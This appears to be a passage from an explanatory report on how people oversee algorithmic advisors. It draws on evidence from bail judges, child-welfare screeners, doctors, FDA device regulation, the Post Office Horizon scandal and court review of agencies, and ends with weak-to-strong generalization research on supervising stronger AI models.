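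On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. But the remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, which means that some people have private information good enough to improve on its recommendations.

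The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups of judges were also similar in age, politics and experience, although far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. The groups seem to have differed in how they used facts the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave a lot of weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating circumstances, which predict more. In a survey, the weaker judges placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges placed more on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

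The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After they heard the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points over the following work periods. The better judges showed no such drop.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count 62 judges in the study, so the better group had only about six. That group is large enough to show that good overrides are possible, but too small to show reliably what kind of judge makes them.

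### A trial in which the score was harsher

The comparison with the algorithm depends on estimates of how people in jail would have behaved if released. A randomised trial can show more directly whether advice helps. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses the first such trial of a pretrial risk score, in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 1,891 first-arrest cases, chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and eight or nine facts about the defendant's record and charges. The judge then either required cash bail or released the defendant on a signature alone.

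An earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), includes counts of how often the judge and the score agreed:

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release on a signature | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Only the score chose cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

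Judges agreed with the score 70 per cent of the time without seeing it. Seeing it raised agreement to 75.5 per cent, so the advice changed about one decision in 18. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi wrongly give 70 per cent as the rate at which judges followed the score.

Those changes did not measurably improve the decisions. Neither unnecessary bail nor releases followed by a new arrest changed significantly. The researchers could not observe what people held on cash bail would have done if released on a signature. But because cases were randomised, the two groups should contain equal shares of people who would stay out of trouble if released that way. Suppose that in each group of 1,000 defendants, 700 are such people. If the judge releases 600 of them on a signature without the score and 620 with it, the score has prevented 20 unnecessary demands for bail, even though nobody can say which 20.

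The score was also harsher than the judge. In more than two thirds of their disagreements, the score recommended cash bail and the judge did not. If the county had followed the score, more people who would not have been arrested again would have faced cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the judge alone clearly does better than the score alone if requiring bail unnecessarily is at least 1.8 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested again. Below that ratio, the data do not settle which is better. Llama 3, an older language model, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts.

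This seems to contradict the study of the mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm beat nearly everyone. The studies differ in their scores, places and outcomes, and also in how they compared judges with the algorithm. Angelova and her colleagues had the algorithm release the same share of defendants as each judge, so it could not do worse by being too strict. In Dane County, the score came with its own cutoff between release and cash bail. A score can rank defendants well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them. A judge who thinks the score is too strict should therefore keep the ranking and change the cutoff for everyone, because overruling the score one defendant at a time adds the noise that Kleinberg's team found.

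The researchers also looked for cases in which the judge should follow the score. They found such cases only where the risks of missed court dates and new crime were fairly high and the score also included a warning of violence. Even then the benefit was tiny. These interim results cover about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, so the full data could show effects that this analysis missed.

### Following advice because it is safer

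A judge may follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. If she releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see her mistake, whereas an unnecessary detention stays hidden. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* points out that this difference may make decision-makers too harsh.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a policy change in Kentucky to study how a recommendation affects judges' decisions beyond the effect of a prediction alone. Judges there could already see each defendant's predicted risk. In June 2011 the state began recommending that they not set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same, so a judge who cared only about the prediction had no reason to change her decisions.

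Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50 per cent for defendants covered by the new recommendation, relative to high-risk defendants, who were not covered. Part of this rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored the predictions, since the policy also told them to consider the risk level. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk.

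Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. Suppose a judge considers the blame for a released defendant's crime four times as bad as detaining someone. She will release defendants only if their risk is below 25 per cent. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, her limit rises to 50 per cent, even though her estimate of the defendant's risk is the same. The results fit this explanation, but also a simpler one, that judges took the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted from them.

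An override rate is a poor measure of trust, because judges may follow a recommendation to avoid blame rather than because they trust it. If the tool's designers had recommended detention instead of leniency, the same motive would have supported the harsher decision. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss 2023) cites earlier work by Albright showing that Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for similar white ones.

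### Overrides about more than risk

In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk score to help judges decide which offenders could avoid prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the score. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The legislature had wanted roughly this trade-off. Judges often deviated from the score, however, and its influence on them declined over time.

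Some of these deviations are hard to call mistakes. Young people reoffend more, so the score rated them as riskier. Following it would have given them longer sentences, but judges were more lenient. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to offend again and still think that his youth makes him less to blame, and better predictions would not resolve that disagreement. Judges also gave Black defendants longer sentences than others with the same score. This cannot be defended in the same way, and the score's designers are very unlikely to have missed a good reason for it.

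Some judges don't use the advice at all. Pruss interviewed 15 judges in Pennsylvania, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission, about a risk score introduced in 2020. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it and called it "useless" and "a waste of time". After years of public criticism, the commission had removed the score's most controversial parts, and judges saw only a small box suggesting that they get more information about defendants at low or high risk. Even judges who liked risk scores in general saw no point in this one. Only 17 per cent of the judges Pruss contacted agreed to take part, and those who did probably knew more about such tools than most judges.

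### The child-welfare score that went wrong

Overrides are most valuable when they catch an advisor's errors, but researchers cannot ethically test this by giving false scores to people who make serious decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault produced false scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers on the county's child-welfare hotline, who decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, the workers saw a score from 1 to 20 that predicted, among other things, whether a child would be removed from home. If the predicted risk of removal was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's permission not to investigate.

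For some time, the system miscalculated some of its inputs, often by recording a family's history as zero. The researchers later worked out the correct scores. Most of the errors were small, but some moved a family in or out of the group that workers had to investigate unless a supervisor agreed to an exception.

The workers took the scores seriously. After the county introduced them, the share of the highest-risk reports that workers chose to investigate rose from 58 to 71 per cent. But they did not follow the scores blindly:

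- When the system showed a report as one they had to investigate, they investigated 66 per cent of the time. When the correct score would not have put it in that group, the figure was 57 per cent.
- When the score shown was between 11 and 15, they investigated about 30 per cent of reports. When that score was too low, they investigated almost 60 per cent.

The second result is more impressive, and later events supported the workers' judgement. When social workers investigated families in that range, they opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

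These workers succeeded where most bail judges failed because they could hear the call and look up the family's real records, including history that the score had counted as zero. This gave them strong private information about the facts the score had got wrong. It also helped that they had learned the job before the score existed, since a new worker who had always relied on it might not have looked at the records. They did less well when the score was too high, and caught such errors clearly only among the highest scores.

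The fault also made the test unusually easy. The score was wrong because it was missing facts that the workers had. If it had included all the right facts but given them the wrong weights, nothing on the workers' screens would have contradicted it. De-Arteaga's team could not have detected that kind of error either, because they used the corrected score as their standard.

### Doctors who trust too much or too little

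People show automation bias when they follow a machine despite evidence that it is wrong, and algorithm aversion when they ignore it because they have seen it make mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too much on risk scores. There is evidence of both problems in medicine.

The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues shows the danger of trusting an advisor too much. One piece of biased AI advice cancelled the benefit of about four good pieces. If more than about a fifth of the advice had been biased in this way, the clinicians would have done better without any.

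Abaluck and colleagues (2021), whom Angelova and her colleagues cite, found the opposite problem among doctors treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Medical guidelines for the condition give advice much as an algorithm would. Measurable differences in how patients would respond did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. This looks much like the result for bail judges, even though doctors have years of training and can examine the patient.

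Departing from a guideline is sometimes right. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people. This group may know when a rule does not fit their own case, though they may just be more confident.

Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists an algorithm's predictions. Angelova and colleagues report that, on average, this made the radiologists more likely to reach the right decision only if they also had contextual information. A doctor who has only the image the algorithm has already analyzed has little private information, so her disagreement is weak evidence that the algorithm is wrong. She has a much better reason to disagree if she knows that the patient had the same shadow on an X-ray ten years ago.

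A hospital that warns its doctors about AI errors may stop some from following bad advice, but it will also lead some to reject good advice, just as opposing experts made jurors doubt sound research along with flawed research. Doctors need to know which cases the program handles badly. Tests against known answers can show them this if the hospital reports the results separately for different kinds of patient.

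### Is human discretion a sufficient safeguard?

In the *Loomis* case, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed the use of a secret risk score at sentencing partly because judges are free to disregard it. The court cited the state's corrections department, which expects its staff to disagree with the score in about 10 per cent of cases, and a guide from the score's developer, which encourages staff to override it. The court expected judges to use the same discretion and required them to explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

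The sentencing judge later said that the score had only corroborated other findings and that Loomis would have received the same sentence without it. The justices accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight.

That reasoning is weaker than it looks, because people are poor at identifying what influenced them, and the Kentucky study shows that a recommendation can change many decisions without adding any new facts. The score was also poor corroboration for ruling out probation, because it rested largely on Loomis's criminal history, which the judge cited as a separate reason. Agreement between two reasons is weak evidence when both draw on the same facts, as is agreement between two advisors whose errors are correlated.

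The figure of 10 per cent does not help either, because overriding the score in one case out of ten improves decisions only if staff choose the right cases. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the algorithm often enough, but most of their overrides made things worse. Discretion protects a defendant from a bad score if the judge is one of the few who can recognise it. Otherwise, it also exposes the defendant to the judge's own errors.

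Any protection a defendant gets from a judge's discretion also depends on which judge he gets, and he has no control over that. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The same magistrate ruled the same way in similar cases about 76 per cent of the time. Two different magistrates did so only about 55 per cent of the time, hardly more than chance.

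Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that courts and legislatures around the world make the same assumption. Green examined 41 such policies and found that they rarely cite evidence that people can provide the oversight they require. Some evidence suggests that people can't. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Green also thinks these policies do harm, because a government can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say. Combined with Albright's explanation, this leaves a gap in responsibility, because the official can blame the recommendation for a bad decision and the agency that bought the algorithm can blame the official.

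Green acknowledges the Allegheny County study as an important exception, because a fully automatic hotline would have missed families whom the workers found. The court in *Loomis* also had a narrower task than Green, since it had to decide whether the sentencing was fair under the Constitution, not whether it was accurate. A human judge can hear a defendant's side and weigh blame and mercy, which a prediction of rearrest leaves out. These are good reasons to keep a judge, but they do not show that the judge will notice when the score is wrong, and the evidence on that is mostly discouraging. Green would require an agency to show that its staff can oversee an algorithm before using it.

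### Which overrides deserve support

The strongest case for an override is a relevant fact that the advisor lacked or got wrong. Manchanda's team looked for decisions that no simple rule based on court data could explain, which made up between 2 and 33 per cent of each magistrate's cases. They read the records for a sample of these decisions, and every one involved an error in the data, charges in another county that the data left out, or a detail the magistrate had mentioned at the hearing. Such facts are common, and an overseer who finds one can write it down for others to check. These findings do not show that the magistrates were right, since a detail from a hearing may be as uninformative as an out-of-state address.

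An override also makes sense when the overseer disagrees with the advisor's values, for example about how many unnecessary demands for bail are acceptable to prevent one crime. Settling such a question once, in public, is better than leaving it to whoever is on duty. The evidence gives little support for overrides based on a general impression, the seriousness of the current charge, or a recent case that went badly.

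### Scoring one's own overrides

Few overseers know whether their overrides help. To find out, an overseer can write down her own answer before seeing the advice, then record the advice, her final decision and, if she overrides, her reason. Once she learns the correct answers, she can count how many of her overrides were right.

She should compare the result with two benchmarks. In the example at the start of this section, an overseer who overrode the advisor in randomly chosen disagreements would be right 25 per cent of the time. If she does better than that, she has some ability to spot the advisor's errors. But if both kinds of error are equally bad, her overrides do more good than harm only when more than 50 per cent of them are right. An overseer who is right in 40 per cent of her overrides should therefore stop overriding, even though she does better than chance.

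It takes many cases to tell whether a supervisor's overrides show skill or luck. If 60 of her first 100 overrides are right, there is only about a 3 per cent chance that someone with a true rate of 50 per cent would have done as well or better. But if she disagrees with the advisor in about 300 of every 1,000 cases and overrides it in a fifth of those, she needs nearly 1,700 cases to reach 100 overrides. A busy radiologist could manage that, but many judges would need years. A court or hospital can learn faster by pooling the overrides of all its staff and comparing the reasons given. It might find that overrides made because "the records are out of date" are right 80 per cent of the time, and those made because "the patient looked unwell" 30 per cent.

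Simple counting would mislead in bail cases, because when a judge detains a defendant, no one learns whether release would have been the right decision. A court can instead compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, or show judges the advice in a random half of cases, as Dane County did. A judge can't use either method alone, so the court has to organise it. If the results show that one reason for overriding is usually right, the court should also consider giving the advisor the information behind that reason. For example, if the algorithm had data on charges in other counties, magistrates would have fewer errors to catch.

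## Licensing an advisor and monitoring it in use

Few doctors or judges see enough cases to learn whether an advisor deserves their trust, but a regulator can make the advisor's manufacturer collect them. Even without knowing how the advisor reasons, the regulator can demand a trial before approving it, limit who may use it and for what, require reports of harm, and order it off the market.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including a lot of software. By September 2026 it had authorised about 1,600 devices that use AI, mostly in radiology, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026).

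### Software that a doctor can check

Congress exempted some software from these rules in 2016, on the theory that a doctor who can check the advice needs less protection from it. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out the four conditions that such software has to meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and measuring equipment.
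- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to her.
- Its purpose is to let her "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely mainly on them.

A program that marks tumours on X-rays fails the first condition, however well it explains its results. A program that matches a kidney patient's records to published treatment guidelines can meet all four, because the doctor can read the guidelines and check whether the program applied them correctly. Software that advises patients directly is never exempt under this test.

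In its current guidance, from January 2026, the FDA recommends telling the doctor in plain language what information the software uses, how the developers built and tested it, and what is missing from the patient's data. One of its examples is a program that suggests what to do after a mammogram. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, but it fails the fourth condition because the doctor cannot tell which facts it takes from the record, which of them influenced its suggestion, or whether the developers tested it on separate cases.

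The doctor also needs time to review the advice. The FDA will not normally regulate a program that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease from a few familiar measurements, but it will if the program predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. It also still regulates alarms for stroke or sepsis as devices. The FDA's reason is that automation bias gets worse when people have to act quickly.

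The FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software drew criticism, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The revised guidance is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA still considers such software a device, but does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may tell a doctor whether to refer a patient with chronic back pain to a spine surgeon. The weakness is that the manufacturer will usually be the first to decide that only one option is appropriate.

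A larger problem is that the exemption depends on whether doctors could check the advice, not on whether they catch its mistakes when they do. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did little to protect clinicians from biased advice. That program read X-rays, so it would not have been exempt, and a written guideline may be easier to check than a highlighted image. But the FDA could find out whether doctors catch the mistakes of each product by asking its developer to plant errors in the advice and count how many of them doctors catch. The FDA currently says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases".

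### What stood behind the approvals

Most AI devices that are not exempt reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to an older one. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) points out that the older product may never have had a rigorous clinical test. Suppose a program could miss two more cancers in every hundred than its predecessor and still count as equivalent. After five such steps, none of them alarming on its own, the newest program could miss ten more in every hundred than the original.

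Abulibdeh's team looked for trials of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, and could link only 34 of them to a registered trial. Most of those trials measured accuracy or another indirect outcome. Only three had a main outcome that patients would care about, such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

Some of the other devices may still have been tested. The researchers could have missed some registered trials, because they found them through links in the FDA's summaries. Many devices had also gone through simpler studies. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 505 of 903 devices had a clinical performance study and 218 had none. The information was missing for the other 180.

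A study of that kind may be enough for a tool that only measures or sharpens an image. It can show that a program recognises tumours, but not that patients live longer, because the additional tumours found may be harmless or doctors may ignore the program. Manufacturers have little reason to find out. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that insurers pay for cleared devices without requiring evidence that patients benefit, and that investors care more about clearance than about patients' results.

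### Recalls

A recalled product may stay on the market if the manufacturer can correct the fault, for example with a software update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of the recalls, and another 44 involved devices that responded late or stopped working. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

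Devices with no reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall in Lee's analysis. Ren's team initially found a similar difference, with manufacturers recalling 7.8 per cent of devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. Much of the gap disappeared once the researchers allowed for other differences between the devices. They estimated that a typical device had a 4.9 per cent chance of a recall in its first year without a study and a 3.7 per cent chance with one, but both estimates are very uncertain. Hardware may explain part of the gap, since testing an algorithm will not reveal faults in the equipment. Manufacturers recalled 12.1 per cent of products that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1 per cent of those that were software alone.

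Among the recalled devices in Ren's study, the most commonly reported problem was that people had not used the device as the manufacturer expected. Testing the software on stored images would also miss this problem.

Recalls are also a poor guide to how often these devices fail, because somebody has to notice the failure first. If a program and a radiologist both overlook a tumour, and the patient falls ill two years later, probably nobody will report the program. *From model failure to system harm* cites 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, of which 16 per cent described actual harm. These reports cannot show how often harm occurs, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices in Lee's study and accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause is pressure from investors to launch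 early, but these companies may also have more customers to notice faults.

### A sepsis score that spread before outsiders tested it

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic, a large supplier of electronic medical records, developed a score to warn hospital staff about patients who might have it. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the score, although the FDA had not reviewed it and Epic had published little about its performance.

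In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients, as Abulibdeh and colleagues also report. In every 1,000 stays, about 66 patients had sepsis. The model flagged 180 patients, but only about 22 of them had sepsis, and it missed the other 44 patients who did.

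Even some of the correct alerts gave doctors no new information. A warning is most useful for patients who have not received antibiotics in time, but only 7 per cent of all sepsis patients were both in that group and caught by the score.

Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to adjust the score before using it. If so, results from one hospital system may not apply to others. But each hospital then needs its own test, and many have no one to run it. In 2022 Epic released a new version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

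In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) later found one reason the original score could look better than it was. The score did well when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but it was close to guessing when they counted only those made before doctors had started to investigate or treat the patient for sepsis. It apparently relied on signs in the records that doctors already suspected sepsis, so its agreement with them was not an independent second opinion.

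### Breast screening with a trial first

Swedish researchers tested AI in breast screening in a randomised trial called MASAI. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program rated each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10. The radiologists could see what the program had marked. This cut the number of readings by 44 per cent, though a person still looked at every image.

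Gommers and colleagues published the trial's main result in *The Lancet* in January 2026. It concerned interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Together with earlier figures from the trial, the results were:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
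| Share of these cancers found by screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The false-positive rate was almost the same, at 1.5 per cent with AI and 1.4 per cent without. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. This result still met the researchers' goal of showing that AI support was not much worse than two radiologists.

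Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers occurred. Some of the additional cancers were probably growing slowly enough that the next screening would have found them, and some might never have caused harm. Finding harmless cancers also raises the percentages in the last row of the table, so the improvement from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent may overstate the benefit. Results from later screening rounds could help to show how much each explanation contributes. The trial took place in one country, with one program and mostly experienced radiologists, and it did not measure deaths.

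Even so, a health service considering this program knows far more than the hospitals that bought the sepsis score did. It can compare what happened to women whose radiologists used the program in ordinary screening with what happened to similar women screened without it at the same time.

### Watching for decline

A trial can only test the version of the program that exists at the time. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study in which manufacturers had updated the software of 44.9 per cent of the radiology AI devices. A program can become less accurate even without an update, for instance when a hospital buys new scanners.

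A single hospital will struggle to notice that a program has become less accurate. Suppose a program missed 10 per cent of cancers when the regulator approved it and now misses 15 per cent. A hospital that screens 10,000 women a year, of whom 60 have cancer, would expect to miss nine cancers instead of six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fifty such hospitals together would expect to miss 450 instead of 300, which chance could hardly explain. Somebody therefore has to combine the hospitals' results, and a regulator can require them all to report in the same way.

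In September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on monitoring how AI-enabled medical devices perform in use, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The agency acknowledged that tests on old data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions (Medical Device Network, 2025).

The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the paper cites two studies that describe this technology as "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current rules. Those studies propose a process closer to how doctors qualify, with examinations, supervised practice and regular reassessment.

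*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains how the FDA's version might work. A device would first take standard tests of medical knowledge and safety. The manufacturer would then check it under more realistic conditions, for example by running it on real patients without anyone acting on its answers. After release, doctors would review samples of its work, and the device would retake the standard tests from time to time. The requirements would be stricter for devices that act with less supervision or whose mistakes could do more harm.

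The comparison with doctors is limited because an AI system may answer a hard question and fail an easy one, whereas a doctor who passes a hard examination can almost certainly handle simple cases. Human credentials are not always informative either, as the first large study of fingerprint examiners showed.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. The trade is reasonable if monitoring would reveal a problem quickly and the FDA would then act on it. There is some reason to doubt this, since 108 of the 182 recalls in Lee's study were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming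 data. To keep a device on the market, the manufacturer would then have to prove that it works, whereas now the FDA usually has to find a reason to remove it.

None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Patients, healthcare providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

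### The Post Office and its computer

English criminal courts used to require proof that a computer had been working properly before they would accept evidence from it. Parliament abolished the requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, found it impractical. The courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise, which saves them from needing an engineer's testimony for every till receipt.

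At about the same time, the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches. It also prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon, including some brought by other prosecutors.

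Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, was wrongly convicted of stealing £74,000 and went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. She had blamed Horizon at her trial. To overcome the presumption, a defendant needed evidence that the system had gone wrong, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of its known errors. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for the prosecution had not told the courts about faults he knew of, but Misra's conviction stood until 2021.

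The presumption is also weaker than it looks when prosecutors select cases by looking for missing money. Suppose a hypothetical system produces 120,000 monthly branch accounts a year and gets 99.99 per cent of them right. If each error creates a false shortfall, there will be 12 false shortfalls a year. If thefts cause another 24 shortfalls, a third of the total are false. A court that knew only the system's overall reliability would badly overestimate the chance that the defendant is guilty.

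No independent body was looking for such a pattern across branches. If one had been, it might have asked why so many people with no criminal record seemed to start stealing after the Post Office installed new software. The subpostmasters eventually exposed the problem by suing together. In 2019 a High Court judge, who had seen Fujitsu's error records and heard experts from both sides, found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal overturned Misra's conviction and 38 others in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

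The presumption outlasted these convictions. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it, and suggested that any change exclude ordinary digital records such as text messages and photographs. Paul Marshall, a barrister, and a group of lawyers and computer scientists had already proposed a compromise in which anyone relying on a computer's output would first disclose the computer's known faults and how its operators manage them. If those documents raised real doubts, they would have to prove the system was reliable. This would have helped Misra, and it would not require an expert for every receipt. However, it depends on honest disclosure, and the Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew was a large part of the scandal.

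### How judges should check the regulator

A regulator can also make mistakes, and companies or patients who think it has made one can go to court. The judge must then review a technical decision by people who know far more about the subject than she does. In the 1970s, David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, two judges on the federal appeals court in Washington, disagreed about how judges should review such decisions.

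In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), carmakers challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to give them another year to meet emission limits. Leventhal, writing for the court, examined how the agency had predicted what the carmakers could achieve and found that the agency had not shown its method to be reliable. Bazelon agreed with the result but did not think that judges could assess the statistics. He would have required the agency to let the carmakers cross-examine its witnesses on the critical points.

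Judges Bazelon and Leventhal returned to the question of how courts should review scientific evidence in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a case about lead in petrol. Bazelon called it "dangerously unreliable" for technically illiterate judges to review that evidence themselves. He thought they should make sure that the agency heard its critics and answered them openly, so that people who understood the science could find the errors. Leventhal replied that Congress had given judges the job of reviewing these decisions, and that they had to learn enough of the science to do it. Otherwise, he argued, an agency could hold every hearing and still reach an unreasonable decision.

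The experiments on how judges assess expert evidence support Bazelon's worry. But a judge reviewing an agency has an easier task than deciding whether a study is sound. She can check whether the agency answered a serious objection, and Goldman thinks even novices can use that sign.

The Supreme Court soon rejected Bazelon's remedy. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), a case about nuclear power, it ruled that courts generally may not make agencies follow more procedures than the law requires. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), it told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. But in *State Farm*, decided the same month, it struck down an agency's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had not adequately explained the decision or considered requiring airbags alone. Since then, agencies have had to consider the relevant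 evidence and give a reasoned explanation. This requirement is closer to Leventhal's view, though judges may not replace the agency's technical judgement with their own.

*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows both what this kind of review can do and how easily judges make technical mistakes. The Supreme Court suspended an air pollution plan because the agency had probably failed to answer an objection about what would happen if some states dropped out. As first published, the majority opinion confused nitrogen oxides, the pollutants at issue, with nitrous oxide (laughing gas). The mistake did not affect the argument, because the judges did not need to know chemistry to see whether the agency had answered the objection.

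A separate line of cases concerns who decides what a law means. Under *Chevron* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024), so judges must now interpret the law themselves. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, and Congress can expressly leave a matter to the agency. The ruling left in place deference to agencies on questions of fact.

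For medical software, legal and technical questions can be hard to separate. Whether a trial shows that a breast-screening program is safe is mainly a technical question, on which a court should still give the FDA considerable deference. But suppose the maker of a sepsis alarm claims the exemption for software whose basis a doctor can "independently review". The FDA's view is that a doctor in a hurry cannot review the basis. Because the law does not mention emergencies, that view is an interpretation, and after *Loper Bright* a judge could reject it. Yet the interpretation depends on a factual claim about how people under time pressure use automated advice, which the FDA is better placed to assess than the judge.

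## Applying the evidence to AI systems stronger than their overseers

Researchers could study doctors, judges and fingerprint examiners because somebody knew, or later learned, the right answers. If an AI system is better at a task than every human, there may be nobody who can check its answers. Researchers therefore study how to oversee such systems by using tasks whose answers they know but hide from the overseer, who is either a less capable model or a person without the relevant training.

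### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the place of the human overseer. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers and measure its accuracy. Then have it answer new questions, some of which it will get wrong.
2. Train a large model on the small model's answers, mistakes included, and measure its accuracy.
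3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, meaning what the large model could achieve with perfect supervision.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (accuracy of large model trained on weak answers − accuracy of small model) / (ceiling − accuracy of small model).

Suppose the small model is right 60 per cent of the time, and the large model is right 74 per cent of the time when trained on the small model's answers and 80 per cent when trained on correct ones. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then 14/20, or 0.7. A PGR of 0 means that the large model is no better than its supervisor. A model with a high PGR can still be unreliable, and the one in this example gets 26 per cent of the questions wrong.

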